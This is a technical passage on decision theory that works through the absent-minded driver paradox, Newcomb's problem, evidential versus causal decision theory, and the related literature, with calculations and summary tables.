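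The driver counts as two agents, one at each exit, who observe nothing, so the problem is solvable. If the agents could follow different policies, the first would drive on and the second would exit, giving a utility of 4. The driver's absent-mindedness adds only the requirement that both agents follow the same policy. Kuhn's trees can't represent this requirement because both exits lie on one path.

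Act-state independence holds when the driver evaluates the plan, because the state of nature consists of the two random draws, whose probabilities don't depend on p. The problem arises when he reaches an exit and asks which one it is. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a state in Savage's theory is independent of the act, whereas "being at the second intersection" depends on what the driver did at the first.

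### Choosing again at the exit

Suppose he has settled on p = 2/3. If he makes the journey 300 times, he reaches the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times, so when he finds himself at an exit, he is at the first with probability 3/5. In general this probability is 1/(1 + p).

He now reconsiders. He holds the 3/5 fixed and picks a new p for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the new p is worth 4p − 3p², and if he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. The average is

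(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

which is largest at p = 1/3. Changing from 2/3 to 1/3 seems to raise his expected utility from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet his preferences are the same as before, and he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. And if he made a habit of using 1/3, the journey would be worth only 1 on average.

The 3/5 was calculated from the plan he has just abandoned. With p = 1/3, the probability of being at the first exit is 3/4, and the best p for that belief is 1/2. Switching to p = 1/2 changes the belief to 2/3, for which the best p is 5/12. If he keeps revising his plan this way, p approaches 4/9, the only plan that is best for the belief that results from it. Piccione and Rubinstein call it the only time-consistent plan, but its expected payoff is only 32/27, or about 1.19.

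Letting the belief vary together with p doesn't recover the original plan either. The average utility per visit to an exit is then 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), which is largest at about p = 0.53. The maximum moves because we divide by the expected number of visits, 1 + p, which also depends on the policy.

If he can't randomise at all, his best plan is to drive on at every exit. When he reaches an exit under this plan, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving the highway has an expected utility of 2, compared with 1 for driving on. But if he would leave at any exit he reached, he can't have passed one already, so he must be at the first exit, where he should drive on.

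### What can he change?

According to Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, there is no paradox or inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and that he knows he will reason in the same way at the other exit. Let q be the probability that he drives on at the other exit. He treats q as fixed and believes he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + q). His two acts are then worth

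exit: 4q/(1 + q)

drive on: (4 − 2q)/(1 + q)

Driving on is better if q is below 2/3, and exiting is better if q is above 2/3. He is willing to randomise as planned only at q = 2/3, where both acts are worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the original plan.

The reason is that the difference between the two numerators, 4 − 6q, is also the slope of the plan's value, 4q − 3q². The slope is zero at the best plan, so changing the action at one exit gains nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that every optimal plan passes this test. An inferior plan can also pass if improving it would require two simultaneous changes, as with the buyer and seller stuck at 5.4. Board finds in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* that an optimal plan can fail if the information sets don't form a partition, as when a driver would recognise the first exit on reaching it but can't tell at the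 second which one he has reached.

In their reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accept that these assumptions restore 2/3 but don't see why they are the only reasonable ones. Why should the driver believe that a change of mind now will be a single event, when the same circumstances may recur? The other responses they discuss make different assumptions:

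- Joseph Halpern lets the driver revise his plan only at the first exit, which gives 2/3.
- Itzhak Gilboa replaces him with two independent agents, each equally likely to come first. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike is 2/3, but there is another in which one always exits and the other always drives on. It is worth 2, which the driver himself can't achieve.
- Barton Lipman describes an approach in which whatever he decides now will also apply later, which gives 4/9.

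The driver's belief can also be disputed. We could divide the probability of each complete journey equally among the exits on it, instead of counting visits. With p = 2/3, the driver thinks he is at the first exit with probability 2/3 instead of 3/5. Driving on is worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so the original plan fails the test that Aumann and colleagues propose.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that a person who forms beliefs this way can also lose money. Suppose a fair coin determines whether he visits a place once or twice on a journey, and he can't tell the visits apart. On each visit he can accept a bet that pays him $1.10 if the journey has one visit and costs him $1 if it has two. He thinks both kinds of journey are equally likely, so he accepts every time. He gains $1.10 on one-visit journeys but loses $2 on two-visit journeys, an average loss of 45 cents per journey.

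Counting visits also has a strange consequence. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) describe a passenger whose car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two identical intersections. At the start, she assigns probability 1/4 to the car passing both. At an intersection, she assigns it probability 1/3, although she was certain she would reach one. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both therefore has an expected loss of $5 at the start but an expected gain of about $3.33 at an intersection. Aumann and colleagues explain that the two purchases belong to different policies. Someone who buys at every intersection holds two tickets whenever the car reaches the second intersection, where a ticket is worth more than its price, and this policy gains $5 on average.

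The debate is about how to value a single act at an exit. Nobody disputes the formula 4p − 3p², and Piccione and Rubinstein themselves regard committing to the plan with the highest value as the right rule. Imperfect recall has worse consequences when there are several players. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that a finite game may then have no equilibrium in behavioural policies.

### Newcomb's problem

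In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which the uncertain fact is a prediction of the choice. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a predictor has forecast that the chooser will take only B, and nothing if it has forecast that she will take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes. The chooser can't see what is in B, and we assume that utility equals money.

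Let a be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice she makes. If we use her choice as evidence about the forecast, the expected utilities are

only B: 1,000,000a

both: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − a)

With a = 0.99, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking only B and $11,000 for taking both boxes. Taking only B has the higher expected payoff whenever a exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than chance. Evidential decision theory uses this calculation.

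In causal decision theory, we note that her choice can't change what is already in the box, so we use the same probability b of a full box for both acts:

only B: 1,000,000b

both: 1,000,000b + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 for every b. With b = 1/2, the two acts are worth $500,000 and $501,000.

The shopkeeper's second remedy doesn't settle the matter. We could introduce states such as "B would be full whatever she took" and "B would be full only if she took B alone", but their probabilities depend on whether the forecast would have been different if she had chosen differently, which is what the two sides disagree about.

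### One problem or two games?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the two answers belong to different games. Let y be the choice and g the forecast. We can factorise their joint distribution in two ways:

- P(y, g) = P(g | y)P(y). The predictor sets how the forecast depends on the choice, and the chooser sets P(y). She should take only B if the predictor is accurate enough.
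- P(y, g) = P(y)P(g). The chooser sets P(y) independently of the forecast, and the predictor sets P(g). She should take both.

A longer version, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), treats a player's strategy as a set of joint distributions. For example, if the chooser decides to take both boxes with probability 3/4, her strategy is the set of all joint distributions in which taking both boxes has that probability. A game is proper if every combination of strategies has exactly one joint distribution in common. If some combination has none, the game is "over-played", and if some combination has several, it is "under-played". Similarly, the closed-loop equations can have no solution or several.

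The combined game is over-played, meaning that the two players can make choices that no joint distribution satisfies. Suppose the predictor fixes an accuracy of 0.99 while the chooser takes both boxes with probability 3/4, independently of the forecast. The forecast can then be right at most 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the fixed accuracy. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question isn't properly posed, and that each game has a definite answer once we say which one is being played. Their argument doesn't depend on the exact accuracy or on whether the forecast comes before or after the choice.

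This may not settle the matter, because the contradiction in the example arises only if the chooser randomises. If she must pick one option with certainty, an accuracy of 0.99 is compatible with independence, and taking only B is better. Wolpert and Benford can still object that her choice then determines the probabilities of the forecasts, whereas in the second game the predictor sets them.

The first game also fits Newcomb's story badly. Wolpert and Benford concede that in conventional game theory the game would need two stages, with the chooser moving first and the predictor responding. In Newcomb's story, the predictor moves first.

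A third possibility is that something else influences both the forecast and the choice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) use a model of this kind in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. The hidden state is "full" or "empty" with equal probability. The chooser takes only B with probability 0.99 if the box is full and 0.01 if it is empty. Conditioning on the act gives $990,000 and $11,000, and intervening on it gives $500,000 and $501,000, so the same model yields both pairs of values above. People who agree on the joint distribution and on what causes what can therefore still disagree about which average to maximise. Wolpert and Benford could reply that intervening replaces the joint distribution with one in which the choice and the forecast are independent, which brings back the second game.

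The causal values also depend on how the modeller describes the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that merging all the hidden states into one, and treating the remaining uncertainty as chance that follows the act, doesn't change the probabilities of anything the agent observes. The evidential values stay the same, but the causal values become equal to them, so a causal decision-maker would take only B. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state. They agree with the other paper that more needs to be specified. They think Savage's framework can't express Newcomb's problem until somebody says whether to use evidential probabilities, causal ones or others.

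### When the chooser can see the forecast

Now suppose the predictor is perfect and the chooser sees the forecast before she chooses. Her policy determines her action from the forecast, and the forecast must equal her action. These two conditions are the closed-loop equations for two agents who see each other's action, where the predictor always copies the chooser's action.

| Her policy | Consistent outcomes | Utility |
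|---|---|---|
| always take only B | one | $1,000,000 |
| always take both | one | $1,000 |
| do what the forecast says | two | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| do the opposite | none | undefined |

The problem remains with a fallible predictor if we require a fixed accuracy, such as 0.99, against all policies. If someone sees the forecast and always does the opposite, every forecast is wrong, so no predictor can guarantee that accuracy.

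We can give the contrary policy a value by treating the forecast as part of the state of nature. If box B is full with probability b regardless of her policy, the contrary policy has an expected value of $1,001,000b, because she takes both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty. With b = 1/2 this is $500,500, the value that Everitt and colleagues calculate for the same behaviour in a version where the chooser can look into the box. Every policy now has exactly one outcome in each state. But the predictor no longer responds to her policy, so the forecasts may be accurate for some policies and always wrong for others.

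### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

Everitt and colleagues extend both decision theories to a person who alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. The value of an act a after a history h is the sum, over all possible next observations e, of

probability of e × (utility of e + value of continuing after e)

There are three candidates for the probability:

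- Action-evidential theory uses P(e | h, a), so only the next act counts as evidence.
- Policy-evidential theory uses P(e | h, π), where π is the whole policy for the remaining steps.
- Causal theory uses P(e | h, do(a)), where do(a) is an intervention on the act. This equals the sum of P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a) over the hidden states s. Past acts count as evidence about s, but the present one doesn't.

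A policy-causal theory would add nothing new. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on future acts doesn't change the probability of the next observation.

If the chooser in Newcomb's problem may look into B first, the two evidential theories assign different values to the policy "look, then take only B whatever you see". Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.99. Under the action-evidential theory, looking is no evidence about the contents, so she assigns probability 1/2 to B being full. Her choice after looking gives her no further evidence, and the policy is worth $500,000. Under the policy-evidential theory, her intention to take only B is evidence from the start that B is full, and the policy is worth $990,000.

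She wouldn't carry it out, though, because after looking she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, whatever she has seen. Everitt and colleagues accept only policies whose later acts will still seem best when the time comes. Under both evidential theories, she therefore refuses to look and takes only B. Under the causal theory, she takes both and doesn't care whether she looks.

However, a causal decision-maker may pay to commit herself in advance to taking only B. Suppose that before the forecast, she can pay $300,000 for a contract that will cost her another $2,000 if she takes both boxes. If she signs, she will take only B, and the predictor will know it. Signing is therefore worth $700,000, compared with $501,000 for refusing and taking both. Under either evidential theory, she expects $990,000 without the contract, so she doesn't sign.

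In another example, the two evidential theories recommend different acts. A parasite infects half the population. It makes people ill (utility −10) and attracts them to cats. A doctor can cure it for a fee of 4. Someone who doesn't see the doctor meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. Petting the kitten is worth 1, but infected people pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Evidential decision-makers leave the kitten alone because petting it would be evidence that they are infected.

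| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| see the doctor | −4 | −4 |
| don't see the doctor, don't pet | −30/7, about −4.29 | −110/31, about −3.55 |

The action-evidential decision-maker sees the doctor, but the policy-evidential one does not, because he takes his intention not to pet a kitten as a sign of good health.

This difference depends on an idle act in the model. If no kitten appears, the person still takes a second act, which has no effect, and the model gives each of his two options probability 1/2. His policy specifies this act too, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of every history in which he is ill and meets no kitten. If we leave out the idle act, the policy-evidential value falls to −210/41, or about −5.12, and he sees the doctor after all. Adding idle acts was harmless in Witsenhausen's model, where they don't change the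 probabilities of the states, but it can change the decision in the policy-evidential theory.

Everitt and colleagues don't think either approach is the final answer, because causal decision-makers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem and evidential ones give up the pleasure of petting the kitten for no benefit.

### Acts of probability zero

Evidential theory needs the conditional probability P(e | a) = P(e and a)/P(a). If the decision-maker is certain that she won't perform a, this ratio is 0/0 and the value of a is undefined. She then can't check that her intended act is the best one, because she can't compare it with a. This is another form of the shopkeeper's circle. She needs an act's value to choose it, and she needs a positive probability for the act to calculate its value, but that probability is her opinion about what she will choose.

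Taking a limit doesn't by itself fix this. Suppose she takes both boxes with a small probability δ, and B is full in a fraction x of those cases. Taking both is then worth $1,000 + $1,000,000x for every positive δ, so the limit as δ approaches 0 depends on x, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The limit is $1,000 if B is always empty when she takes both, and $1,001,000 if it is always full.

Everitt and colleagues require the model to be action-positive, meaning that each act has a positive probability in every hidden state and after every possible history. This ensures that all the conditional probabilities exist, but it means the agent's model of herself doesn't match her actual policy, which is deterministic. They accept this mismatch because they are interested in planning rather than in modelling errors. Even with this requirement, the values aren't robust, because they depend on how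 the model divides a very small probability among the hidden states.

Conditioning on a whole policy also requires that the acts it prescribes together have positive probability. If each of two acts has probability 1/2 at every step, a prescribed sequence of ten acts has probability 1/1,024, but an infinite sequence has probability 0. Everitt and colleagues therefore give the agent a finite lifetime, so that she conditions on finitely many acts.

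Another remedy is to specify the probabilities of results given acts directly in the model instead of deriving them from a joint distribution. Transition kernels in Markov decision processes do this, and so does the causal formula if the model specifies P(e | s, a) for every act. The value of an act then doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform it. But the modeller must still decide what those probabilities are, and in Newcomb's problem that is what the original dispute is about.

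### Which policies and acts have values

Moving from acts to policies solves the driver's problem because the disagreement is entirely about a choice made halfway through. It doesn't help with Newcomb's original problem, which has only one decision and no observation before it, so a deterministic policy is just an act.

| Problem | Does a policy have a value? | Does a single act have a value? |
|---|---|---|
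| Absent-minded driver | yes, 4p − 3p² | only given a belief about which exit he is at and a policy for the other exit |
| Newcomb's story without further specification | no | no |
| Newcomb's problem with evidential or causal probabilities specified | yes | yes, the same as the policy |
| Perfect forecast that the chooser can see | only if she ignores the forecast | not if the act contradicts the forecast |
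| Evidential theory with an act of probability zero | not if the policy includes that act | no |
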